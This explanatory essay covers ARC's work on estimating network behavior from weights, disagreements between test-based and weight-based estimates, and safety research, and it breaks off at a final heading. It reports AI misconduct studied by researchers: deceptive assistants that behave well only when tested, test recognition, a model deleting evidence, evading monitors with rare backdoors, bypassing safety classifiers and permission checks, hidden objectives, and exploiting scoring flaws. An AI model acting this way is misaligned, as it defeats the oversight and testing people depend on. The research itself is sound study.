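A network's behavior is much easier to estimate when its weights are random than when they are trained. Training adjusts the weights together to perform a task, and the resulting behavior can depend on relationships that low-order cumulants miss.

Suppose that three neurons each output +1 or −1, half the time each, and that training has made their product always +1. Any two of them are independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that stops at second order would calculate a one in eight chance that all three are +1, but the true chance is one in four. A third-order method would detect this relationship, but training could create the same kind among 20 neurons. A layer of 256 neurons contains more than 10^29 groups of 20, far too many to check.

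The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects an estimator for trained networks to need advice about which of these higher-order relationships to track. It compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step is a way to update the advice each time training changes the weights. ARC says the inductive step will be much harder.

Wu and colleagues may have seen a small sign of the problem when they used their estimates to train one network to copy another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that their estimates became less accurate as the copy learned, because its weights were no longer random.

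### A trained network with ten weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at each step to update a set of neurons.

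The first network that ARC analyzed has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers, u and then v, and has to identify the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It gets this wrong for about one pair in 13,000 when the numbers are independent and Gaussian with mean 0.

ARC built a perfect version by hand. After both steps, its neurons hold max(0, v − u) and max(0, u − v), the same values as in the alarm network. ARC's version subtracts one from the other and selects the first number if the result is positive and the second if it is negative.

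The trained network's weights are close to this design. If each pair (u, v) is a point on a plane, the network's ReLUs divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the network's decision depends on a weighted sum of u and v. In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active and the weights guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, which lie around the line u = v, both neurons are active and the network in effect compares c·u with d·v, where c and d are positive numbers calculated from its weights.

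If c and d were equal, the network would switch its answer exactly on the diagonal. In fact they differ by about one part in 2^11, or 2,048, so it switches on a slightly tilted line and gives the wrong answer for points between that line and the diagonal. A slope that differs from 1 by 1/2,048 tilts the line by half that amount, 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one such sliver in each of the two wedges, so together they cover an angle of 1/2,048. Every direction from the origin is equally likely for these inputs, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is

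(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This estimate is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. Calculating it takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for a comparable estimate.

### Counting the surprises

An accurate estimate might still leave part of a network unexplained. To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC uses surprise accounting, which counts a fact that had one chance in 2^k of being true as k bits of surprise. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on plus the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation.

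For the ten-weight network, the Alignment Research Center counts the following.

| Fact about the weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of the two numbers in the weighted sum is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That these two numbers agree to one part in 2^11, in two wedges | 22 |

The total is 40 bits. Steps that would be valid for any weights, such as the geometry, add nothing to it. The calculation leaves almost no surprise because it gives nearly the exact accuracy.

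ARC compares the total surprise with the number of bits of optimization, a measure of how strongly training selected these weights over others. An explanation provides full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than that number. A higher total means the explanation treats as a coincidence something that training brought about for a reason. ARC considers 40 bits of optimization plausible for this network, since training probably had to make the numbers in the last row nearly equal. But this is a judgment that would be hard to make for a large network.

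The accounting also penalizes explanations that only list cases. Checking every wedge was reasonable when there were six, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In a much deeper network, checking them all would take more bits than storing the weights, and the weights' size in bits is an upper limit on how much optimization went into them.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network finds the second largest of three numbers, with four neurons and 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would now have taken too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions with one calculation. The resulting estimates of the network's accuracy were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the first one. It also used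 its analysis to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, handles ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for features in it that a person could recognize. One neuron holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. If the network has read 1, 3 and 5, the first neuron holds about 3 and the second about 2. Three more neurons compare the latest number with a running maximum, and two of them leave out one of the earlier numbers.

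These leave-one-out maximums are useful for the task because the maximum without the largest number is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten and is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. Eleven of the 16 are still unexplained, and most of those have dense connections to the others. ARC's descriptions of the remaining five are approximate, and it can't calculate how much the approximations affect the final answer.

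The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no good estimate of this network's accuracy from its weights. But running the network once takes about 2,900 multiplications, and a laptop can do 10,000 runs in under a second, enough to measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that estimating the accuracy from the weights as well as these sample runs do would be a major research breakthrough, and it has published the weights as a challenge.

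Some readers of the post soon worked out more of the network, including a simple formula that fits several neurons' activity well. But a formula fitted to observed activity is not an estimate from the weights, because it doesn't show that the weights must produce that activity. When ARC announced its contest on random networks in June 2026, it still described trained networks as hard to estimate, even tiny ones.

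The AlgZoo results show that understanding many of a network's parts is not enough to calculate its error rate. They don't quite prove that estimating a trillion-parameter language model's behavior from its weights is hopeless, since ARC did much of the analysis by hand and hopes that an algorithm will eventually do it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC is continuing because of a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. According to the principle, an estimator given a suitable explanation can learn about an average from a network's structure at least as well as a tester can by running the network on random inputs.

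The Alignment Research Center states it as follows. A network M has weights θ and takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For every architecture there is an estimator, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

- **Time.** The estimator takes at most a constant multiple of (1/ε²) × (the time for one run of M).
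- **Error.** Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² × (the variance of M's output for a fixed context, averaged over contexts).
- **Method.** The estimator is mechanistic.

The first two conditions match what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, the estimator gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take. If a behavior occurs in 30% of outputs whatever the context, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the typical error can be at most 0.01 × √0.21, or about half a percentage point.

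If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could just contain the answer. The context c prevents this. With a language model, c might be the first half of a prompt and x the second half. The estimator then has to give the behavior rate for a randomly chosen first half, and there are far too many first halves for a short explanation to list the rate for each.

ARC illustrates why explanations are necessary with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Presuming independence gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs is enough to detect the difference. An estimator can match this only if it is given an explanation of why the average differs from 0.5. Different parts of the circuit may use the same inputs, as in the two-clause network, and the explanation can include this. Or it may be that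 only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator has time to check all 1,024 combinations.

The conjecture is based on the idea that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold and point out that it implies it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies.

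ARC had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite. On December 4, 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues) reported that this is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The improvement is possible in several particular cases, including random formulas like the ones in 3-SAT. The original principle, which requires only that an estimator match sampling, is still open.

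### What counts as mechanistic

The third condition of the principle has no formal definition, so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle as a whole. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer gives a working rule that one should never assume unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as to its outputs. If two neurons were correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not treat them as correlated in general.

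Winer gives the example of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose that 480 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do. A sampler would estimate 48%. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the share is one half and that different numbers are independent, so the 1,000 results don't change its estimate for the unchecked numbers. The sample had 20 fewer even cases than the expected 500, so the overall estimate falls by only 20 in about a billion and stays at almost exactly 50%. The mechanistic estimate is better here because the true share is extremely close to one half.

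Mechanistic methods can use random numbers, as the estimator did here, but they can't generalize from a random sample. Even after a hundred identical outputs, a mechanistic estimator may not predict the same output next unless it has an explanation for them. Where the presumption of independence is wrong and no explanation is available, a mechanistic estimate can be much worse than one made by counting sampled outputs.

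ARC accepts this drawback because it is worried about networks that behave well only when someone is watching. A sample of such a network's behavior would be misleading, and a sample of its internal activity might be too. An estimator that never extrapolates from observed behavior can't be misled in this way, but it depends on the explanation being correct. ARC does not require the estimator to check the explanation, and instead relies on the process that produces explanations to be accurate on average.

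### Finding the explanations

Even if an explanation of a network exists, a developer may not be able to find it from the weights alone. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, an analyst who had only the finished network could not explain it efficiently.

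In response, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm follows the training process and builds up the explanation as the weights change, using at most a constant multiple of training's computing time. The center suggests that doubling the cost of training would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. This would not help outsiders who download the weights of a finished model, unless the developer also published the explanation.

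The explanation could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable, because only the estimator uses it. But people would then have trouble noticing if the explanation were wrong.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has only partial results for trained weights so far. By November 2025, it had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights, but it hadn't fully solved even that case. ARC's June 2026 post says that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem about identifying structure and using it in an estimate. Winer adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

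Another obstacle is that no formula describes what people type into a chatbot, whereas ARC's random-network results assume Gaussian inputs, whose distribution has an exact formula. Winer argues that the estimator can learn about real inputs from samples, because nobody has optimized those inputs to look safe, and use mechanistic reasoning only for the network. For example, if the inputs were known to be Gaussian with an unknown mean, the estimator could infer the mean from data and calculate the rest. ARC has spent little time on more realistic cases.

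In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano is much more confident that explanations exist than that finding them is practical. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people so broadly that ARC's work is obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

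## Real and apparent disagreements between estimates

A developer who applies several of these methods to one model will often get numbers that seem to conflict. Writing out what each number refers to resolves many of these conflicts. Two estimates of a behavior rate disagree only if they can't both be right, which requires that they refer to the same behavior, input distribution and running conditions.

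People who compare models often measure different behaviors. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Another set could reverse the order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5, but is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Two testers could therefore agree about how both models behave but disagree about which is safer. Mythos 5.1 also declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more wrong ones.

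The input distribution can change estimates even more. GPT-5.4's harassment rate was 21% on challenging prompts and 0.063% in ordinary use. Estimates also depend on how the model is run. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block some requests about biology and hacking, so a tester who counts answers to such requests should find fewer from Fable 5.1. The number of attempts is another running condition. For one model on the same requests, Angell and colleagues reported 1.6% from a single reply to each request and 74.0% from 10,000 replies to each.

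Even when everything matches, two different numbers may be compatible. A million clean runs put an upper limit of 3 in a million on the rate. If an analysis of the weights gives one in a billion, it is below that limit, so the two results agree even though one number is 3,000 times the other.

### A low average and an alarming worst case

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions about doses. One question in 10,000 gives a child's weight in pounds, and the chatbot gets the dose wrong for 60% of these because it reads the weight as kilograms. It gets only one in 100,000 of the other questions wrong. The overall error rate is

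0.0001 × 0.6 + 0.9999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00007,

or 7 in 100,000. One team samples ordinary questions and reports this figure. Another team tries unusual questions and reports that the chatbot gets most children's doses wrong when the weight is in pounds. Both are right. In a million questions there will be about 70 wrong doses, and about 60 of them will come from just 100 questions.

The first team's figure helps predict how many errors the pharmacy will see, and the second team's helps find the fault. If a children's clinic uses the same chatbot and a tenth of its questions include a weight in pounds, the error rate there will be about 6%.

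The two figures do limit each other. If a group makes up a share s of the inputs and shows the behavior at a rate q, then the overall rate p must be at least s × q. If the second team had claimed that 1% of the pharmacy's questions gave a weight in pounds, the overall rate would have to be at least 0.6%. That would contradict the first team's 7 in 100,000, so at least one of the teams would have made a mistake.

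Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 provides a real example. Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or overstated what the user had authorized, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. An AI agent that disables permission checks is alarming even though the rate is low, and a million completions could still include up to 100 of these cases.

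### Running the network where the predictions differ

When two estimates really conflict, running the network can sometimes settle the matter. Nobody can run it on every input, but anyone with the weights can run it on a discriminating input, one where the two estimates predict different outputs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, strings such as "())(" were discriminating inputs for the counting rule and the nesting rule.

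Suppose an agent sometimes deletes wanted files when it tidies a folder. One researcher thinks it deletes files that look like duplicates, and another thinks it deletes old files. If most duplicates in the test folders are also old, both explanations fit the test results about equally well. The researchers would predict different results for a recently created duplicate, so testing the agent on one would tell them more than debating the overall deletion rate.

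If the outputs are random, one run may not be enough to tell which account is right. Suppose the first account predicts that the agent will delete the new duplicate 80% of the time, and the second predicts 5%. The researchers could run the agent ten times and accept the first account if the agent deletes the duplicate at least four times, and the second otherwise. Whichever account is right, this rule picks the wrong one about one time in a thousand.

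Sometimes any input can help show which estimate is wrong. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), passes on the answer together with x, then computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the output is always 1. But an estimator that works through the network one layer at a time may miss the connection between x and the first answer. It would then treat the two answers as separate coin tosses and estimate that the network outputs 1 half the time. If that estimate were right, ten runs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all giving 1, as they do. The runs show that the estimate is wrong, but a researcher still has to examine the network's structure to learn that both layers compute the same function.

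Running the network on an input shows only what it does with that input under those conditions. The account that predicted the result correctly may fail on other inputs or under other conditions. The input includes everything in the model's context, so a researcher who copies a user's request into an obviously artificial test has not run the same input.

### When nobody can run the deciding test

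Some disagreements are about rates too low to measure by sampling. Suppose one method puts a behavior's rate at one in a billion and another puts it at one in a trillion. Over a trillion queries, the first rate implies about 1,000 cases and the second implies one. But a tester would need about 3 billion runs without the behavior to reject the higher estimate with 95% confidence, and the methods may not identify any inputs to test.

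A model could in principle take advantage of this. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic notes that a model could put security holes in code so rarely that testing before release would probably miss them, although they would very likely appear at some point in use. One of its tests measures whether the model has the skill this would take. Anthropic told the model how many times it would run and asked it to output the word "BACKDOOR" at least once overall, but never in the 10% of transcripts that a monitor would hypothetically check. If each run decides independently and the expected total is λ outputs, the chance of success is about

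e^(−0.1λ) − e^(−λ).

The first term is the chance that the word never appears in the checked transcripts, and the second is the chance that it never appears at all. The best λ is about 2.6, which succeeds about 70% of the time. A model would need very fine control over its own probabilities to do this across millions of runs.

In other cases, an input that would settle the disagreement exists, but nobody can construct it. Suppose a network misbehaves only if the prompt contains the two prime factors of a certain 1,000-digit number. A researcher who understood the network might see that it checks for the factors, but couldn't write a prompt that contains them. Every test would show normal behavior until someone factored the number.

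Other disagreements are about the inputs the network will receive. Two forecasters may agree that an agent deletes wanted files in 5% of shared folders and 0.1% of private ones. If one expects 10% of next year's folders to be shared and the other expects 50%, their forecasts of the overall rate will be about 0.6% and 2.6%. They can't find out who is right by running the agent. They will have to wait for next year's folders or find better evidence about what users will do.

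### An engineering assistant that passes every test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses an imaginary engineering assistant to show how little we may learn from a test that finds no failures. The assistant reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Its developer wants it never to suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. A second program, the catastrophe detector C, checks whether an action would cause such harm. The developer can use C during training, but running it on every suggestion after release would cost too much.

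The usual precaution is adversarial training. A group of testers, called a red team, looks for project descriptions that lead to a catastrophic suggestion, and the developer trains the assistant until those descriptions no longer do. Alignment Research Center lists three ways this can fail. Users may try inputs the red team never considered. Some users may search for dangerous inputs with more resources than the red team had. The assistant may also deliberately avoid catastrophic suggestions whenever it suspects it is in training.

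The last case is the hardest to detect. Suppose a red team is testing an assistant that is either benign or deceptive. The benign assistant never aims at harm. The deceptive one would suggest a catastrophic action if it had a real opportunity, but it behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it mistakes a test for a real opportunity only once in a billion prompts. If the red team tries a million prompts, the benign assistant will pass them all, and the deceptive one has a 99.9% chance of doing the same. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence about which assistant the red team has.

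One person can say that an assistant passed a million tests and another that it may be dangerous without contradicting each other. They would disagree if the first person also concluded that the assistant will be safe in use.

ARC proposes to treat the red team's method of generating prompts as an input distribution, and to estimate the catastrophe rate on it without finding a catastrophic prompt. The estimate wouldn't have to be accurate, because a catastrophic action is so complicated that a benign assistant would almost never suggest one by accident. Even a rate of one in a billion for a deceptive assistant would be far higher, so an estimator would only have to detect that the assistant deliberately does harm under some conditions.

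One difficulty is that ARC doesn't yet know how to build the detector. The obvious choice is a weaker AI system that the developer trusts, with extra time to examine each suggestion. If this system wrongly flags one harmless suggestion in a million, the measured rates for the two assistants will be 1,000 and 1,001 in a billion, too close to distinguish with a rough estimate. If the detector always misses certain harmful actions, and the deceptive assistant can identify them, the deceptive assistant's measured rate may be no higher than the benign assistant's.

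The other difficulty is the input distribution. The red team could add random noise to its prompts to cover more possibilities. At the extreme, a distribution that includes every possible prompt is certain to include any catastrophic ones, but most of its prompts would be nothing like those the assistant will receive in use. The assistant may also expect an opportunity that the red team doesn't know about or can't imitate. ARC's examples are a cryptographic puzzle that the assistant thinks someone will solve and a prediction about society based on principles nobody else understands. ARC hopes that an estimator could use whatever the assistant knows about its future inputs, but it has no method for this. When ARC published the scenario, its methods had not done better than importance sampling in experiments.

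### Suppressing the signs of test recognition

Real models do recognize tests, so their developers face a milder version of the same problem. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025). A scenario the model took to be real would help settle this, but the model recognized most of Anthropic's scenarios as tests. Anthropic's researchers therefore kept the scenarios and changed the model's activations.

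Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the experiment. The main test had 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit serious misconduct. In one, the model learns that a scan is about to expose its past wrongdoing, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance period without leaving a record. The researchers chose 14 directions in activation space that seemed related to recognizing a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting sentences. For example, they subtracted the activations for a sentence about an AI having a conversation from those for a sentence about an AI undergoing testing. They then reran the scenarios, each time pushing the model's activations away from one direction at every token.

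They repeated this with some of the directions on two other tests. The table gives the results.

| Test | Model mentioned a test | Misconduct, unchanged model | Misconduct, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the main test, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing most of them led to misconduct in 5% of scenarios or fewer, and suppressing some led to none. Pushing the model along ten random features with the same strength caused no misconduct, so strong interference alone doesn't explain the main result.

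The original score of zero correctly measured how the model behaved in these scenarios. The experiment indicates that the score depended partly on the model recognizing them as tests, so we shouldn't expect exactly zero in similar situations that the model takes to be real. But recognition can't explain the whole improvement over earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous version, misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios without any interference.

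Sonnet 4.5 might not misbehave 8–9% of the time if it took the scenarios to be real. That figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. The researchers also adjusted the strength of the push by trial and error to get the largest effect that didn't garble the model's output. They left out the transcripts that were garbled anyway.

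The push may also have changed more than test recognition. The altered model deleted the evidence in the scenario above without reasoning about the deletion at all, which is unusual when models misbehave without interference. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that the push had damaged its reasoning. A direction could also combine test recognition with ethical behavior, but the researchers consider this less likely because the contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad conduct. The feature for fake or suspicious content presumably responds to real fraud as well as to artificial tests, so suppressing it might make a model behave worse in real situations too.

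One check involved no interference with the model. The researchers measured how active four of the features were in 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misconduct weakly, but better than chance. This supports the idea that recognizing a test affects behavior even without interference, though the effect seems small. The effect doesn't require the model to be hiding anything, since, as Anthropic points out, noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

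For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training material that it suspected of encouraging test recognition, including all scenarios that resembled the misconduct tests. It then repeated the experiment with somewhat different directions and tests. Suppressing recognition modestly increased misconduct in simulated conversations, but random features had a similar, weaker effect. On tests of deception and flattery, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen directions did, and some of the chosen directions improved the model's behavior. A blackmail test was the only one where some of the chosen directions slightly increased misconduct and the random features did not. Anthropic concluded that test recognition affected Opus 4.5 noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5, but noted that the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

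Reports on models from 2026 describe similar effects. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing recognition led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behavior. For Claude Mythos Preview, the increase was mainly in cooperation with human misuse, according to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity seems to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behavior have been modest so far. Recognition itself has become more common. According to cheema, a judge linked recognition to one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

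Hsu and Arnesen found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in real use. This does not necessarily contradict the suppression experiments, because the two groups made different comparisons. Anthropic used the same scenarios with and without test recognition, while Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real situations that called for a similar decision. The two groups also studied different models and kinds of misconduct. Recognizing a test could make a model behave better, but the model could still behave worse in the test than in ordinary work if the test contained much stronger temptations.

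peralice found a related difference for Fable 5.2. The model cheated in almost none of the environments built to tempt it, but when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with known flaws in the scoring, it exploited them. That is only one task, but it shows why a low cheating rate on obvious traps may not carry over to tasks that nobody designed as traps.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

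In all these experiments, nobody knew the right answer in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of these flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that appeared only in the documents. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

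Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents about the flaws the model exploited. Their success is therefore weaker evidence for studying a model's internals than it looks, because an experiment with only four teams can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. The fourth team saw odd behavior but didn't find the cause. Its failure doesn't contradict the other teams' findings, since failing to find an objective isn't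 the same as estimating that none exists.

Researchers can get some information about a model's hidden objectives without looking at its activations. Marks and colleagues found that their model could reveal information about the flaws when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, which its secrecy training hadn't covered. Anthropic later used the same technique on Opus 4.5, having it write the user's next message in the misconduct scenarios. The model sometimes wrote that the scenario was a test, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript.

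In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger comparison with *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviors. Each model has one of 14 behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a particular country, and doesn't reveal it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for reading the models' internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read replies, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent, apparently because it used that evidence poorly.

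The two studies seem to disagree about the value of access to internals, but they measured different things. Marks and colleagues asked human experts to find the objective behind a pattern of behavior, and gave some of them the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues asked an AI agent to identify the behavior itself. How the researchers planted a behavior also made a large difference. In *AuditBench*, models that learned a behavior from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behavior. Marks and colleagues had used invented documents.

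## How much weight each estimate deserves

Researchers who plant an objective in a model can check which auditors found it, but the developer of an ordinary model has no known answer to check against. The developer may calculate one rate for a behavior from the weights, measure a very different rate in tests, and have no input that would show which is right. They then have to decide how much to trust each estimate.

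There are two simple rules for choosing between conflicting estimates of a network's behavior, but each gives the wrong answer in cases where people later learned the truth. One is to prefer the estimate based more directly on the weights, and the other is to prefer the observed frequency. There is a good argument for each rule.

### Trusting the weights

Tests show only a small selection of a network's outputs, but the weights determine all of them, so an analysis of the weights can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives the example of a network that computes ReLU(x − 10), where x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is above zero for about one input in 10^23. No feasible sample could distinguish this network from one that always outputs zero, but anyone who reads the formula can look up the rate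 in a table of the normal distribution.

The rule would be safe if the analysis were always complete. According to the matching sampling principle, an estimator with a suitable explanation can do at least as well as sampling. The Alignment Research Center concludes that if the estimator does worse, the explanation must have left something out. But a developer usually can't tell from an explanation whether it is complete.

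The estimate may have missed an input that two conditions share. In the center's example, a circuit outputs 1 only if "x1 and x2" and "x2 and x3" are both true, where each x is a random bit. Treating the two conditions as independent ignores the shared x2 and gives a rate of 1/16, but the true rate is 1/8. Someone who ran the circuit on 1,000 random inputs would see about 125 ones, while the estimate predicts 62 or 63. That gap is about eight standard errors, so they should trust the count over the estimate.

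The missing connection can be much harder to find. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) estimates how many solutions a³ + b³ = c³ has in positive whole numbers. There are about N² pairs of numbers up to N, and a number around N³ has roughly one chance in 3N² of being a cube. If cubes were scattered at random, the expected number of solutions would therefore grow slowly but without limit, from about one for numbers up to 100 to two up to 10,000 and three up to a million.

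A search up to a million finds no solutions. The random-scattering argument had put the probability that a solution exists at 1, and the probability of finding none in this range at about 5%, so the search was a warning but didn't refute the argument. There are no solutions of any size. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and mathematicians showed that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way.

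### Trusting the count

Sampling a network's outputs doesn't require understanding the network, so a misunderstanding can't spoil the result. It would work even if someone had scrambled the network's code. If a network returns 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs, the rate of other outputs is almost certainly below 0.3%, whatever happens inside. Christiano and colleagues call such a sample "much more convincing" than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because the argument might have overlooked something important.

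But counting tells you little about events too rare to show up in the count. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The argument that failed for cubes predicts infinitely many solutions here, very thinly spread. Nobody knew of one until 1988, when a counterexample disproved the conjecture. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Before then, anyone who concluded from the observed frequency of zero that no solutions exist would have been wrong.

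The same kind of argument was wrong about cubes and right about fourth powers, so neither rule works in general. How much a test should count depends on whether it would probably have come out differently if the other estimate were right. Running the small circuit a thousand times would almost certainly have exposed the wrong estimate, but a thousand runs of ReLU(x − 10) would give all zeros whether or not the network can ever output anything else.

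### A hundred identical outputs

Suppose a network takes n bits as input and outputs either +1 or −1. Someone predicts from its structure that the outputs average 0, then runs it on 100 random inputs and gets +1 every time.

A sampler would now estimate the average as 1. A purely deductive estimator, which the Alignment Research Center is trying to build, would give 100/2^n, because it includes the 100 known outputs but still estimates that the others average 0. If n is 100, its answer is about 8 × 10^-29.

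Wu works out the same case for a circuit that outputs 0 or 1, starting from an estimate of one half. Ten input bits give 1,024 possible inputs. After 100 inputs have been checked and all gave 1, the deductive estimate is (100 + 924/2)/1,024, or about 0.55.

How the inputs were chosen also affects the two methods differently. If someone had searched for 100 inputs that give +1, the sampler's estimate would be worthless. The deductive estimate would still correctly summarize the available information, because those 100 outputs contribute the same amount to the average regardless of how they were found.

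ARC accepts 100/2^n as the right answer for its estimator because the estimator is meant to work out what a given explanation implies. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a proof checker, which doesn't search for proofs. If the network always outputs +1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should report 1 once it has that explanation. Until then, the mismatch between 100 identical outputs and an estimate near zero is useful because it shows that the estimator is missing an explanation, which an estimate of 1 based only on the sample would hide.

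A person deciding what to believe should also consider the outputs already observed. If the structural argument were complete and the outputs behaved like coin tosses, 100 outputs of +1 in a row would have a probability of 2^-100, or about 10^-30. Suppose the person initially gave only a one-in-a-million chance that the argument missed something that makes every output +1. After 100 such outputs, the odds that it did are more than 10^24 to 1. The person should expect the next output to be +1, even without knowing why, and should look for the reason.

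This is consistent with ARC's position. Christiano and colleagues describe a deductive estimate as reasoning forward from a network's definition, and sampling as reasoning backward from outputs to some unknown fact about the network. They expect realistic reasoning to need both. They also consider a case where twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) suddenly stop appearing at the predicted rate. They write that people should at some point stop betting on the prediction, however good the argument for it looks.

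Nobody knows whether there is always an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but think it may be impossible to prove, because a proof would have to rule out every possible grand coincidence.

### After 10,000 clean runs

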